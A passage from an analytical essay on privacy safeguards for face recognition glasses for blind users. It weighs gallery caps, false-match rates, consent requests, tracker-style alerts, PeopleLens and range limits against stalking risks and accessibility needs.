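Multiplying this by the number of strangers gives the expected number of false alerts. The middle column of the table uses 1 in 10,000, the illustrative rate from the earlier example of a man waiting to hear one name. The much lower rate in the right-hand column comes from a laboratory test described below.

| Enrolled faces | False alerts per 1,000 strangers, f = 1 in 10,000 | False alerts per 1,000 strangers, f = 1 in 1.4 million |
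|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0007 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.04 |
| 150 | 15 | 0.11 |
| 5,000 | 393 | 3.6 |

The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent, meaning that a false match with one enrolled person doesn't change the chance of a false match with another. In a real gallery it often does. A stranger who looks like one of three enrolled sisters probably looks like the other two, so a few strangers cause several false matches each while most cause none. This clustering makes the formula overestimate how many strangers trigger an alert. Regardless of how the errors cluster, the chance that a stranger triggers an alert can't exceed N × f, as long as f is the average chance of a false match per comparison for that gallery and those strangers.

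The right average is hard to know because a user's relatives and neighbors often share an age group and ancestry with the people she passes, and such pairs produce more false matches than random pairs. The formula also counts each stranger once, but glasses that take a picture every second may check the same person many times.

### What NIST's one-to-many tests found

NIST also tests how well programs search a gallery for one face. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had achieved top performance in the latest round. In *Face Recognition*, a talk about NIST's results, Grother (2026) described adding his own 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people. Ten recent programs then searched for him using other photos. They ranked the portrait first with a high score even for some pictures in shadow or with his head turned by 90 degrees, though most programs failed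 for a few of the hardest pictures.

By that standard, 150 faces is a tiny gallery. But Grother's demonstration covers one man who was in the gallery, and a device must also return no match for people who aren't. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7*, Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021) measured how well programs do both, with galleries closer in size to OrCam's. They simulated 567 flights with 420 passengers each, using photos of travelers entering and leaving the United States. They set each program's threshold so that only 1 in 3,333 searches for someone outside the gallery returned a match.

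The best program missed 0.13% of travelers when the gallery held one photo of each, and 0.02% when it held an average of six. A maker with limited memory therefore has to choose between storing more people and storing more photos of each, and OrCam's limit of 150 or 75 may be an example.

The researchers also tried galleries of 42,000 people, with thresholds that kept the rate of false alerts the same. The same program's miss rate rose from 0.13% to 0.61%, and other programs' rates rose more. The rate for a 2020 program from Rank One, the company that later licensed software to Meta, rose from 1.06% to 5.71%. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) summarizes a study by Vareto and colleagues that found a similar pattern. In galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people, the share of searches that ranked the right person first fell roughly in line with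 the logarithm of the gallery's size, so each tenfold increase in size lowered that share by about the same amount.

The flight test also gives a rough value for f. If 1 in 3,333 searches produced a false alert among 420 faces, the rate for each comparison was about 1 in 1.4 million (3,333 × 420), again assuming independence. At that rate, a gallery of 150 would produce about one false alert per 9,000 strangers. Accuracy alone would give a maker with such a program little reason to stop at 50 or 150 faces.

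### Why glasses may do worse

The travelers in the flight test had mostly stopped and looked at a camera. Grother says programs work within a "capture envelope", a range of head angles, lighting, sharpness and other conditions, and people on the street are often outside it. Grother's results show that poor pictures increase false matches, which affect strangers, as well as missed matches. Turning the head to the side raised both kinds of error, and a face picture of 32 by 24 pixels could get a high score against a different person. A face at the far end of a corridor may be about that small in a picture from glasses.

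The false match rate also differs between groups. Grother reports that thresholds meant to allow a false alert in 1 of 500 searches produced a rate of 1 in 16 for East Asian women. A user in Seoul or Taipei could therefore get many more false alerts than average for a gallery of the same size.

NIST's *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, from 2017, comes closer to street conditions because the people in its videos were mostly unaware of the cameras. But the programs it tested are nearly a decade old. A device such as OrCam's, which works without an internet connection, may also need a smaller model than the ones companies send to NIST. The device's real false match rate could fall between the table's two columns or be worse than both, and only a test on the glasses would show which.

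### One place is enough for a stalker

A cap on enrolled faces does almost nothing against stalking, because a stalker needs to enroll only one person, such as a former partner or a stranger whose profile he found online. Even someone who wants to know which of his partner's friends visit their home would seldom need to enroll more than a dozen or two.

A smaller gallery of enrolled faces doesn't make a stalker's alerts less reliable. How often the device mistakes another woman for the target depends on the target's template and the match threshold, not on how many other people he has enrolled. If a low cap let the maker keep more pictures of each person, the stalker would benefit too.

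A cap on enrolled faces, unlike a rule that permits only live pictures, lets a blind survivor enroll her former partner so that the device warns her when he is nearby. Enrolling him takes only one place.

### What a cap does prevent

A cap can stop someone from enrolling everyone on a street, in an office or at a demonstration. With a limit of 50 faces per gallery, a user would need 12 galleries to cover 600 residents of a neighborhood and 100 to cover a protest of 5,000 people.

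How much this matters depends on how faces get into the gallery. Haider needed less than a minute to enroll a new person on the MyEye Pro, but each person had to stand in front of him, so nobody can enroll a crowd of marchers that way, whatever the cap. Glasses that stored every face in view, as the unfinished code in Meta's app would have done, could collect a crowd's faces in an afternoon. A cap on such glasses has to include unnamed faces, or the number of people the user can name later will keep growing. Blink's cap does include them. If two new people came to the door every day and never returned, an empty Blink library would be full after 25 days, before the first face expired.

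Pooling accounts weakens the cap. Ten people who can each enroll 50 faces can cover 500 between them, and one person may be able to open several accounts. Ten OrCams would cost £37,000 at RNIB's price, while ten copies of a free app would cost nothing. Several people can also share one gallery. On Ring cameras, for example, only the account owner can manage the library, but shared users see the names in alerts.

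Capping the number of faces on each device is better than searching across accounts, even though a determined group can get around the cap. To look for the same faces, or the same group of users, across many accounts, a maker would have to collect face templates that might otherwise stay on each user's device. The resulting collection would be far larger than any user could build.

### Who runs out of places

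Under a cap of 50, the blind teacher with 140 pupils could enroll fewer than two full classes of 28. OrCam's cap of 100 would cover three classes and leave 16 places for everyone else she knows. A cap of 150 would let her enroll every pupil but only ten colleagues, friends and relatives. Under any of these caps, a blind member of a congregation of 300, or a blind employee in a large office, would have to leave out at least half the people there.

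Users will probably first enroll the people closest to them, whose voices they know best. A tight cap therefore mostly excludes acquaintances, whose names would be the most useful to hear.

Caps of this size also let blind people recognize far fewer faces than sighted people can. Grother puts human capacity at about 5,000 faces, though this varies from person to person. A cap of 5,000 would come closer to equal access, but it would also let someone enroll a whole protest. No cap can allow a teacher to enroll 140 pupils and also prevent someone else from enrolling 140 marchers. A cap of several hundred seems a reasonable compromise for an assistive device, because it would cover the teacher's pupils, colleagues and family but not a whole district.

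### Limits on adding and replacing people

A rate limit of five people a day would not delay a stalker, because he would enroll his target on the first day. It would make someone who wanted 5,000 faces take 1,000 days to enroll them. But the teacher, who wants her pupils' names in the first week of school, would need 28 days to enroll them all.

An allowance that refills slowly would suit the teacher better. Suppose a user can add 150 people at once and regains five places each week, up to a maximum of 150. The teacher enrolls all 140 pupils in September, and her allowance is full again 28 weeks later, well before the next school year. No user could add more than 150 + 5 × 52 = 410 people in a year.

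A cap on the number of enrolled faces does not limit replacements. Ring and Blink let an owner delete a profile and use the place for someone else, so someone could enroll one stranger after another without reaching the cap. A maker could keep a deleted person's place locked for a month. But a user who deleted a friend's profile at the friend's request would then lose that place for the month, as would a user who deleted a profile to replace bad pictures. The app could make an exception for enrolling the same person again, but to recognize that person it would have to keep the template the user had just asked it to delete. A limit on additions avoids this problem because it does not penalize deletion.

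### Expiry dates

Ring deletes a new, unnamed face if its cameras don't recognize the person again within 30 days. For named people, it deletes the whole library after 180 days without any recognition, so a match with one person restarts the period for everyone. If a man's cameras keep recognizing other visitors, his former partner's template could stay in his library for years after her last visit. Blink's rule is worded similarly and may work the same way.

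A separate deletion countdown for each enrolled face, restarted whenever the device sees that person, would better protect a stalking victim. It would help most after she had moved away and least if her stalker still saw her regularly. It would also affect legitimate users. The man whose nieces visit once a year would lose their faces between visits. The harm would be more serious for the survivor who relies on the device to tell her when her former partner is near. If he stayed away for six months, the device would delete his face and would not alert her when he came back. An app with this rule would have to warn users before deleting a face and offer a simple way to renew it.

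Face templates stay usable for years, so they still need to expire. Grother reports that missed matches increase slowly between 10 and 15 years after enrollment, and that accuracy is best for people enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60. Teenagers' faces change faster, and one program missed 15.5% of women ten years after they were enrolled as young teenagers.

Temporary enrollments, where the user chooses the end date, burden users less than automatic expiry. The teacher could set her pupils' faces to be deleted at the end of the school year, and someone at a conference could keep the other guests' faces for three days. This removes faces that honest users would otherwise forget to delete. A stalker will choose the longest period available, so temporary enrollment restrains him only if the maker sets a maximum for everyone.

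### Rotating lists and higher caps on request

With a rotating list, the user stores many people but the device compares faces with only some of them at a time. The teacher could switch on one class of 28 for each lesson. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, that would reduce false alerts from about 14 to about 3 per 1,000 strangers, and it would keep the glasses from announcing her pupils when she meets them at the supermarket. But the other faces remain stored, so a rotating list doesn't prevent cataloguing unless a cap also covers the full list. It also doesn't stop a stalker with one target, because he would leave that person switched on.

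A maker could also raise the cap for users who ask. These requests are easier to review than a survivor's request to enroll someone from an old photo, because the reviewer needs to know only how many people the user meets, not who they are. A school could confirm that a teacher has five classes without sending any pupil's name or picture. People without an employer to vouch for them, such as members of a large congregation, would find it harder to show their need, which is another reason to start with a generous cap. The maker would also have to answer before the term begins, because a teacher with 140 names to learn needs the higher cap in September.

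## Telling enrolled people and asking their consent

A cap on enrolled faces doesn't help a woman whose stalker has enrolled only her. She can't object either, because she doesn't know he has done it. Enrollee notification is a message telling a person that someone has enrolled their face, with or without a request for consent. The published instructions for Envision, Seeing AI and OrCam describe no such message. A maker could combine it with several rules:

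- With notice after the fact, the device starts recognizing the person at once and a message informs them.
- With consent before activation, the device stores the face template but doesn't use it until the person agrees.
- With periodic renewal, the permission ends after a set time unless the person confirms it.
- With a right to withdraw, the person can end the enrollment whenever they like.

A device that only notifies enrolled people will keep announcing a person's name even if the notice never reaches them. Requiring consent protects a target better, because the device stays silent if the request never arrives, but consent also burdens a blind user more than notice does.

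### A consent request, step by step

Suppose that a blind man wants his glasses to recognize a colleague, Anna.

1. He photographs Anna and enters her name. The glasses compute a template and mark it inactive.
2. He enters Anna's phone number.
3. The maker's server sends that number his name, a short explanation and a link.
4. Anna opens the link and answers yes or no. If she doesn't answer within two weeks, the glasses delete the template.
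5. If she agrees, the server sends a permission to the glasses, which then start announcing her name.
6. Anna keeps the link in case she wants to withdraw later.

A face template contains no contact details, so the maker of the glasses or app depends on the user to supply the enrolled person's phone number. A stalker can enter the number of a second phone he owns and give the consent himself. A simple notice fails in the same way, because it goes to him instead of the target. Sending a code to the number doesn't help, since a correct reply shows only that whoever answered has the phone, not that the phone belongs to the person in the picture.

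A maker could make it harder for a stalker to answer his own consent request by checking the face of whoever replies. The page linked in the request would take a new picture, run a liveness check and send a face template to the user's glasses, which would activate the enrollment only if the new template matched the stored one. The stalker would then have to get a picture of the target past the liveness check. If he failed, the enrollment would stay inactive and the target would be protected, but she still wouldn't learn that someone had tried to enroll her.

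### Why verified accounts require a face database

To warn the real Anna, the maker would need a way to find her contact details from her face. It could invite people to register their faces with a verified account, search the register whenever a user enrolled someone, and send the notice to the matching account. Facebook already held people's accounts and tagged photos, so Accessibility Bot could leave out those who had switched off Facebook's tag suggestions.

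*Cardea* (2016) describes a system of this kind for photography. Bystanders register with a cloud server, which recognizes them in other people's pictures and applies their privacy preferences. *BLINDSPOT* (2025), which presents a rival system, objects that Cardea creates a central database of sensitive biometric data. Storing templates only on each user's device avoids such a database, but a register would create one that also includes people who had never bought the product.

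The people who most need a warning would also take the greatest risk by joining the register. A woman in hiding would have to give one company her face and her current phone number, and anyone who misused the register could look her up.

Searching a large register also produces errors, since false matches increase with the number of faces. With 10 million accounts and the false-match rate of 1 in 1.4 million from NIST's simulated flights, each search would find about seven wrong accounts. The maker could notify only the best match, but if the enrolled person had never registered, that match would be a stranger, who would receive an alarming message about someone they had never met.

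### Letting a person's phone broadcast a preference

A device could query nearby phones instead of asking the user for an address. *I-Pic* (Aditya, Sen and colleagues, 2016) describes a camera system in which bystanders' phones broadcast whether their owners want to appear in photographs. The system edits pictures and doesn't deal with enrolled faces, but it faces a similar problem because the camera must learn what one person wants without identifying everyone nearby.

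If a phone broadcast only "please blur me", the camera couldn't tell which face the message referred to. If it also broadcast a face template, a neighbor could collect the templates of people he had never seen, because Bluetooth signals pass through walls. I-Pic avoids both problems in five steps:

1. Each person chooses an online service, called an agent, and gives it photos from which it learns to recognize them.
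2. Their phone regularly broadcasts an encrypted preference and the agent's web address. The encryption key changes every 15 minutes.
3. When someone takes a picture, the camera finds the faces, computes a list of numbers for each and encrypts the lists.
4. The photographer's agent and the bystander's agent jointly calculate a score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where the x's come from the picture and the w's describe the bystander's face. The cryptography lets them check the score against a threshold without showing each other the numbers.
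5. If the score passes, the camera receives the key, reads the preference and blurs the face if the person asked for that. If it doesn't pass, the camera learns nothing about the person.

I-Pic also blurs every face that it can't match to a nearby phone. *Privacy Intelligence* (2020), a survey of research on image privacy, calls I-Pic and Cardea less practical because they apply only to people who have registered. That criticism doesn't account for I-Pic's blurring of people who haven't registered.

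Glasses built on the same principle would say "Anna" only if a nearby phone confirmed that the face belonged to someone who had agreed to be named. The user would never enter a contact address. The agents would still have to check that people register their own faces, or a stalker could register the target's. No single company would hold every face, but each person would have to trust an agent with theirs.

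Aditya and colleagues tested I-Pic on 687 faces in 120 pictures. They assigned a preference to be shown to the 185 people who were posing, and chose a preference at random for the other 502. I-Pic violated the preferences of 97 people, or 14%. It can violate only a preference to be blurred, so the 14% understates how often it fails people who have that preference. If about half of the 502 had it, I-Pic failed to blur about 39% of the people who were supposed to be blurred.

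Most of these failures happened because the software didn't detect a face and so left it visible. This would matter less for glasses, since they can't name a face they haven't detected. Speed would be a bigger obstacle, because a user who wants to greet a friend can wait only a second or two. Finding the faces in one picture often took 25 seconds on the tablet used in 2016, though current hardware is faster.

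Aditya and colleagues designed I-Pic for cooperative photographers and acknowledged that others could use a different camera. In their survey of 227 people, 96% said they cared about bystanders' privacy when taking pictures, but the respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks. A stalker won't comply out of courtesy, but a maker could build the check into its glasses so that ordinary users couldn't turn it off. This would protect the target only from that maker's glasses.

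### How phones warn about unknown trackers

Phones already warn people about hidden location trackers. *DULT Threat Model* (Delano, Lowell and Prabhu, 2026), a draft standards document for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), explains how the trackers work. A small tag sends out a Bluetooth signal, strangers' phones report where they picked it up, and the tag's owner looks up the location. The target's phone can also pick up the signal and notice that an unfamiliar tag keeps traveling with her.

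Apple and Google introduced a joint specification for these alerts in May 2024, according to *A Tale of Three Location Trackers* (2025). It covers iPhones from iOS 17.5 and Android phones from version 6.0, and the supporting brands include AirTag, SmartTag and Tile. The June 2026 draft by Ledvina, Eddinger and colleagues (2026), *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers*, sets out what a tag must do:

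- It must broadcast a recognizable signal while it is away from its owner, if the owner can see its location or could at any time in the past 24 hours.
- It must switch to "separated" mode once it has been away from the owner's phone for more than 30 minutes. In one permitted version, it switches only after the owner has also received a newer location.
- In separated mode, it must keep the same Bluetooth address for 24 hours so that a phone can recognize it again. Near its owner, it changes the address every 15 minutes, which makes the owner harder to track.

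AirTag tracking alerts work, but not always and not quickly. In *AirTag-Facilitated Stalking Protection*, Gerhardt, Fassl and colleagues gave people a disguised AirTag and told them the study was about activity tracking. USENIX, which hosted the research, reports that most of them received a warning within 24 hours. Some evidently didn't, and a stalker can learn where someone sleeps within a day.

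In *Stop Following Me!*, Turk and Hutchings (2024) also found problems with the availability, usability and effectiveness of trackers' anti-stalking features. In *AirCatch*, Mishra, Noubir and colleagues (2026) describe the protections as uneven, often unable to work across brands, and slow in crowded places. Delano and colleagues add that a target may not hear a tracker's sound through a car seat, and that people may learn to ignore the warnings after repeated false alarms on public transport.

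A common standard might reduce these differences, but it isn't finished. IETF's *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers (dult)*, the working group's document list from early 2026, showed that the drafts on tags and on finding them had expired. In August, Delano and colleagues still described the protocol as under development.

### Why a stored face gives no such signal

A tracker has to transmit for its owner to learn anything, so the target's phone may be able to detect it. Face recognition puts nothing on her that her phone could detect. A face template can stay in a gallery for years without sending a signal, and the camera only receives light from her face when she comes into view.

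The glasses could broadcast that face recognition is running, but the phones of people near any blind user would then raise an alert, without identifying whose faces were in the gallery. Identifying them would require putting face data in the signal or using a matching system like I-Pic's.

Tracker alerts also treat the owner's absence as a sign of misuse, so a tag causes no alert while its owner is nearby. This prevents false alarms about a friend's keys but, as Delano and colleagues point out, hides a tag that someone has put in the car of a partner he lives with. The same rule would exempt every pair of recognition glasses in use, because the user is always with them.

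The joint specification shows that competing companies can agree on a warning for people who aren't their customers. To warn people whose faces have been enrolled, though, the companies would first need a way to contact them. Trackers avoid this problem because the tag is close enough to the target's phone for the phone to detect it.

### A test in a café

Perera, Pantidi and Regenbrecht (2026), in *Why Do You Know That About Me?*, let 54 people try face recognition glasses or meet people wearing them. Most participants were university students, and the average age was 25. The researchers filmed each participant for two minutes and trained the system on about 150 pictures per person. They also ran each face through PimEyes in advance and stored a short description from the results.

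Participants first introduced themselves for three minutes while everyone wore glasses that displayed only names. They then spent ten minutes in a public café, supposedly looking for a pub quiz partner. The 20 "paid users" could read information from the web about anyone in the system. The 17 "free users" saw less, and the 17 "non-users" had no glasses.

Participants disliked the imbalance, even some who benefited from it. One paid user said that knowing who someone is when they don't know you "just gets really creepy really quickly". Several non-users felt at a disadvantage in conversation. Participants also objected to the system identifying people without their explicit consent. The only everyday use they accepted was help remembering the names of people they had already met, which is close to what familiar-face recognition offers.

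This supports a private gallery over face search, but the study looked at general social use, not blind people's needs. The questionnaire scores differed only slightly between the two situations, and the researchers gave them little weight because they hadn't validated the questionnaire. The interviews are stronger evidence of why people objected than of how common the objections would be.

Perera and colleagues propose two principles, symmetry and explicit consent. Under symmetry, how much users can learn about others depends on how much they are willing to disclose. The researchers admit that explicit consent is difficult to obtain. Perera, Regenbrecht and colleagues had earlier tried a symmetrical arrangement with 50 people and simulated recognition in *Don't look at me like that*. The woman in the 2021 corridor study had described something similar when she imagined blind convention-goers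 exchanging pictures.

Some café participants suggested that a device should recognize only other users. This symmetry makes sense at a convention, but it would prevent a blind man from enrolling his sister, who probably doesn't own recognition glasses. She can already recognize him by looking, so letting him hear her name makes their meeting more equal. Symmetry also does little against a former partner, who has no reason to hide his name from a woman who already knows it.

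Consent can work on a small scale, as it did with the café staff. Nine of the ten employees agreed to register, some with fictional details, and the glasses displayed "Unknown" for anyone who hadn't registered. The researchers could ask each employee in person, so they didn't need contact addresses. But the system had to process a customer's face before it could display "Unknown". An enrolled person's consent doesn't cover bystanders whose faces a device compares with the enrolled faces.

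### When the old enrollment was agreed to

A former partner who enrolled the target during the relationship may have had her full consent. In that case, she would have learned nothing new from a notice and would have agreed to a consent request. She now needs a way to withdraw that consent.

With periodic renewal, an enrolled person can end her enrollment by ignoring the next request. The table assumes that she leaves at a random point between renewals, and that an honest user has 40 enrolled people, who fail to answer 5% of requests.

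| Renewal period | Average time the former partner keeps her template | Requests a year for 40 people | Requests left unanswered each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 6 months | 40 | 2 |
| Three months | 6 to 7 weeks | 160 | 8 |
| One month | About 2 weeks | 480 | 24 |

If enrolled people renew their consent only once a year, a stalker could have months of use before the next request, but monthly requests would soon tire the user's friends. Renewal can also fail if the request goes to a device the target left behind. Mina, the survivor in Refuge's account, had left her smartwatch with her abuser, and a man who has his former partner's old phone could reply to the request as her. A new face check at each renewal would make that harder.

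Withdrawal is faster, since it can take effect on the day she leaves. She has to remember the enrollment and reach the maker from a new phone, so the maker should send occasional reminders and accept requests through a second address. The maker can demand less proof for a withdrawal than for a consent, because wrongly removing one name from a blind user's gallery does less harm than wrongly accepting a consent, which could help a stalker. But it should still check who is asking, or an abuser could isolate a blind partner by removing her friends from her gallery.

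The withdrawal of consent also has to reach the former partner's device. OrCam's device works without Wi-Fi, and he could keep other glasses offline to block the withdrawal. A maker could program the device to stop using a face template if it hasn't confirmed the permission with a server in the past week. But the device would then stop naming everyone enrolled if a blind user traveled for more than a week without internet.

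Short-lived permissions also require the maker to keep its service running. If Envision adopted them and later ended its service, its users' galleries would stop working. If it instead removed the permission check so that its planned final version of the app could run offline, enrolled people could no longer withdraw their consent.

The former partner may notice the withdrawal and retaliate. The maker could keep the target's name in his list but never announce it, so the withdrawal would look to him like missed matches. But this would also mislead honest users, who might think a friend was absent when the friend had withdrawn. Whether or not the maker hides the withdrawal, it should also prevent the former partner from enrolling her again without new consent.

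### The other abusers, and consent under pressure

A former partner who has only old photos of a woman, or a stranger who has her pictures from social media, can send the enrollment notice to himself, so notice alone doesn't stop him. Requiring her consent with a face check does stop him, because she won't answer the request, unless he manages to fake the check. If he sends the request to her own account, she learns that he is interested in her, which may be a useful warning.

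Consent requests could become a form of harassment. A man could use them to reach a woman who has blocked his number, and a reply such as "declined" would confirm that her address still works. The maker should therefore allow no personal text in requests, let people block all requests, and give the user the same response whether the person refuses or doesn't answer.

Requiring consent protects least against a household member who enrolls his partner's friends, because the friends may readily agree and the system doesn't require the partner's consent. A friend could later withdraw, but only if she learned what he was doing.

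A controlling partner can also force the target to agree. Delano and colleagues describe a composite case, based on reports from the field, in which an abuser insists on access to his partner's phone. She can't safely install an app that scans for trackers or receive an alert, because the abuser would see it. A consent request would arrive on the same phone, and he could approve it by holding the phone up to her face.

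The maker can't detect that pressure, but it can make sure she is still able to withdraw her consent after she has left. Delano and colleagues suggest that someone in her situation might benefit from reading a log of tracker alerts on another device. A list of enrollments could help in the same way if she could see it on a borrowed computer or with an advocate's help, and nothing appeared on her own phone.

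### What it costs blind users and the people they know

A consent request from an app for blind people reveals that the sender is probably blind or has low vision. Friends will usually know this already, but a new colleague may not, and the sender may prefer to choose when to mention it. Neutral wording in the request helps only if sighted people use the product too.

Hiding the user's identity in a consent request would protect their privacy, but few people would let an unnamed person enroll their face. For tracker alerts, Delano and colleagues recommend showing no more than the last two digits of the owner's phone number, or a masked email address, because the owner may be innocent. A woman might recognize her former partner from two digits, but she couldn't identify a stranger who asked to enroll her face.

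Having to wait for replies is another drawback of asking for consent first. If the parents of 80% of the blind teacher's 140 pupils answered in the first week of school, she still couldn't enroll the other 28. If she could notify parents after enrolling their children, she could begin at once, and parents could object later.

For people who have no phone or can't easily use a web form, the device could play the consent request aloud and record a spoken yes while their face is in view of the camera. This requires no contact address, but without one the maker can't send a reminder or a link for withdrawing consent. The maker would need to accept withdrawals by post or through another person.

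A parent normally has to consent for a child, as the blind man's sister could for his nieces. Consent is harder to handle when the parents have separated. In another of Delano and colleagues' composite cases, an abusive parent plants a tag on a child to find the other parent's new home. A father could likewise consent to enrolling his own child, then use the child's face to find the mother when she and the child are out together. Asking both parents would help, but the maker would need to know who they are and how to reach them.

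None of these measures suits the blind survivor, because a notice would alert her former partner and he would refuse a consent request. In a system like I-Pic's, his phone could broadcast a refusal that would keep her glasses silent as he approached.

A survivor would need an exemption, but a stalker might obtain it too. Makers of tracking tags have already faced a similar problem. Tile offers an "Anti-Theft" mode that hides a tag from people who scan for it with Tile's own feature, provided the owner submits an ID and a selfie. Delano and colleagues reject this, because knowing the owner's identity helps only if the target finds the tag, and the mode makes that less likely. If a stalker obtained an exemption meant for survivors, the maker would have his name on file, but his target wouldn't know there was anything to report.

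## Limiting what the device reports and records

Even when a stalker has a good face template of his target, the device's maker can limit what the device does with it. The device could give her name only when he asks or only at close range, and it could keep no record of sightings.

### Microsoft's PeopleLens

PeopleLens, a research headset for blind children, has several of these limits, though its designers chose most of them to help the wearer rather than to prevent stalking. *Social Sensemaking with AI* (Morrison, Cutrell and colleagues, 2021) describes seven months of design work with TH, a 12-year-old blind boy. He wore a HoloLens, Microsoft's augmented reality headset, with the display removed. When he looked at an enrolled person, he heard their name from their direction. A short "bump" meant someone was in view, and a click meant the system hadn't identified them.

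An earlier version also told TH who was looking at him and gave an overview of everyone nearby. He had asked for everything at once, but by the end of that session he had flopped on the floor, exhausted. The researchers then limited the output to a name, given only when he looked directly at someone. This version was easier to use, at least for TH.

The researchers asked parents for permission before enrolling TH's classmates, and the parents of 23 of the 30 children agreed. The researchers discarded the pictures once the system had learned the faces. *Enabling meaningful use of AI-infused educational technologies for children with blindness* (Morrison, Cutrell and colleagues, 2021) describes a later pilot with three blind boys aged 7 to 13, in which teachers enrolled people through a tablet app. According to Microsoft, by March 2022 people enrolled themselves by taking their own pictures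 with a phone attached to the headset, which kept the face templates but not the pictures.

TH had wanted PeopleLens to help him find friends, but at school he mostly used it to keep track of his teachers. When he heard the door, he wanted to know who had left. His mother wasn't surprised. "Knowing where the adults are keeps you from getting in trouble," she said. During a family lunch he turned toward the people he was talking to, which he had seldom done before, but in drama class he still walked through the middle of groups.

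The three educators in the pilot all gave PeopleLens the top rating for teaching social skills. But each boy used it for less than two hours in total, and the researchers already worked with the educators they recruited. In 14 minutes of test footage, the software named people correctly from single frames only 18% of the time. Tracking people across frames helped, but Morrison and colleagues don't report by how much.

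In 2022, Microsoft said PeopleLens was a prototype and not for sale, and it sought blind children aged 5 to 11 for a three-month study led by the University of Bristol. Later classroom results were less encouraging. *Put Your Hands Up*, a study of five children with mixed visual abilities, found that an AI headset made their interactions more complex. Jones (2025), in *Investigating mixed visual joint attention*, followed one blind girl with and without such a headset. The girl once tried to get her classmates' attention without knowing they had left the room. The headset was probably PeopleLens, since Microsoft sponsored Jones's doctoral thesis and Morrison helped supervise it. There is no sign that Microsoft has turned PeopleLens into a product.

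### Recognition on request

OrCam's manual mode names someone only when the user touches the device, whereas its automatic modes scan continuously. Suppose a stalker's target is in the camera's view for 10 seconds. A device that scans continuously has all 10 seconds to recognize her. If it scanned only on request, the stalker would have to make a request every 10 seconds, or 360 an hour, to be sure of not missing her. If the maker capped requests at 60 an hour and he spaced them evenly, the chance that one fell while she was in view would be 10 ÷ 60, or about 17%.

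A blind guest at a party might use face recognition 20 times in an evening, often several times in a row, so an hourly limit would suit her better than a forced pause between requests.

Limiting recognition to when the user requests it mainly prevents him from leaving the device to watch for someone unattended. That is most of what the device adds for a sighted former partner, who already knows the victim's face. The limit does much less against a sighted stranger with pictures from social media, because he can watch the street himself and request recognition only when a woman looks like the one in the pictures.

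If the device identifies people only when asked, blind users miss chances to greet friends, because they have no reason to ask when they don't know a friend is nearby. A blind survivor who wants a warning about her former partner also can't keep asking all day.

A device could detect people continuously but give names only on request. The user would hear a bump sound when someone came near and could then ask who it was. This works in a quiet office, but on a busy street the sounds would be almost constant.

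PeopleLens instead treated a look as the request, which requires no button and suits greetings, since people usually face those they greet. A stalker would have to keep facing the door he was watching instead of looking at his phone. But TH also used the function in a way nobody had planned. During 54 minutes of the family lunch, he moved his head from side to side 28 times to hear again the names of people he was already talking to. Morrison and colleagues suggest that this refreshed his memory of where everyone was. These repeats alone would have used about half of an allowance of 60 requests an hour.

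### Names only at conversational distance

In Microsoft's 2022 version, the wearer heard a bump for anyone up to 10 meters away but a name only within 4 meters. The camera also had to detect both of the person's ears, so the person had to be roughly facing the wearer. If a woman's former partner has to come that close for the device to name her, she can usually see him too. A stranger would also have to stand where she could notice him, though she wouldn't recognize him.

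Most devices already have a limited range because distant faces take up few pixels. The width of a face in a picture is roughly

face width in pixels = (N × w) ÷ (2 × d × tan(θ ÷ 2))

where N is the width of the picture in pixels, w the width of the face, d the distance and θ the angle that the camera covers. The table assumes a face 15 centimeters wide and an angle of 60 degrees. A width of 1,344 pixels matches the color camera in TH's headset, and the other camera has three times as many.

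| Distance | Face width, 1,344-pixel camera | Face width, 4,032-pixel camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 meters | 116 pixels | 349 pixels |
| 4 meters | 44 pixels | 131 pixels |
| 10 meters | 17 pixels | 52 pixels |
| 20 meters, across a wide street | 9 pixels | 26 pixels |

A face 12 meters from the sharper camera appears as large in the image as a face 4 meters from the other camera. A maker therefore can't rely on poor cameras to keep the recognition range short and needs to limit it in software. The limit will be approximate, because distances estimated from flat pictures are unreliable, as Morrison and colleagues found in the PeopleLens pilot.

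A range limit also reduces the number of bystanders whose faces the device compares with the gallery. A camera that identifies people up to 20 meters away covers 25 times as much ground as one limited to 4 meters. Faces that appear very small in the image are more likely to cause false matches, so the limit protects women who resemble the target.

Four meters is a short range for honest users. Two people walking toward each other at 1.4 meters per second cover that distance in about 1.4 seconds, so a friend may have passed before the device recognizes them and speaks their name. In a hall of 20 by 30 meters, a 4-meter radius covers only about 8% of the floor, so a blind user would have to walk around to find anyone. The survivor would get her warning when her former partner was almost in front of her.

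A limit of 10 meters seems a better compromise. It would cover about half of that hall and give two people walking toward each other about 3.6 seconds before they meet. The device would still not announce a person to a stalker on the far side of a wide street.

### Sighting histories, remote alerts and shared galleries

A blind woman greeting a friend needs the name while the friend is close enough to answer. A history of sightings still shows the name after the friend has gone, an alert to another phone sends it to someone who may be miles away, and a shared gallery lets other people's devices recognize the friend too. These features add little to a greeting, but they help a stalker a great deal because his main difficulty is that he has to be near the target and know where to wait.

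Suppose a man wears his glasses around a district for four weeks, and the app records five matches with his former partner near the station, all at about 8:10 a.m. He now knows when and where to find her. He could note each sighting by hand, but an automatic history saves him the effort and makes her routine easy to see.

A history also endangers blind users. A controlling partner who can open a blind woman's phone could read whom she met, where and when. But a survivor might want a history as evidence that her former partner had broken a protection order. She could dictate a note after each alert, although a court might find an automatic log more convincing.

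PeopleLens removed people from its map of the room after 10 seconds without detecting them, and its designers avoided storing pictures, times or locations that someone could misuse. During the pilot, however, the system logged when each game started and stopped, and the researchers processed the positions of people it had identified. These data were anonymous and used for research. A similar log kept to find faults in a product could become a history of sightings, even if the product offered no such feature, so makers have to limit logs too.

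Remote alerts let an abuser follow what a camera sees without being there, as home cameras already do. Blind users have a good reason to send names to a second device, such as a watch or a braille display, but they carry that device with them. A maker could allow alerts only on devices within a few meters of the camera, which would still let a deafblind user read a friend's name on a braille display.

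Sharing a gallery increases the number of cameras that can recognize the same person. If each user has a 2% chance of passing the target on a given day, and users move around independently, the chance that at least one of 20 users passes her is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A blind couple with the same friends might also want to share a gallery. They could instead ask each friend to agree separately for each device, which takes longer but lets the friend know who can recognize them.

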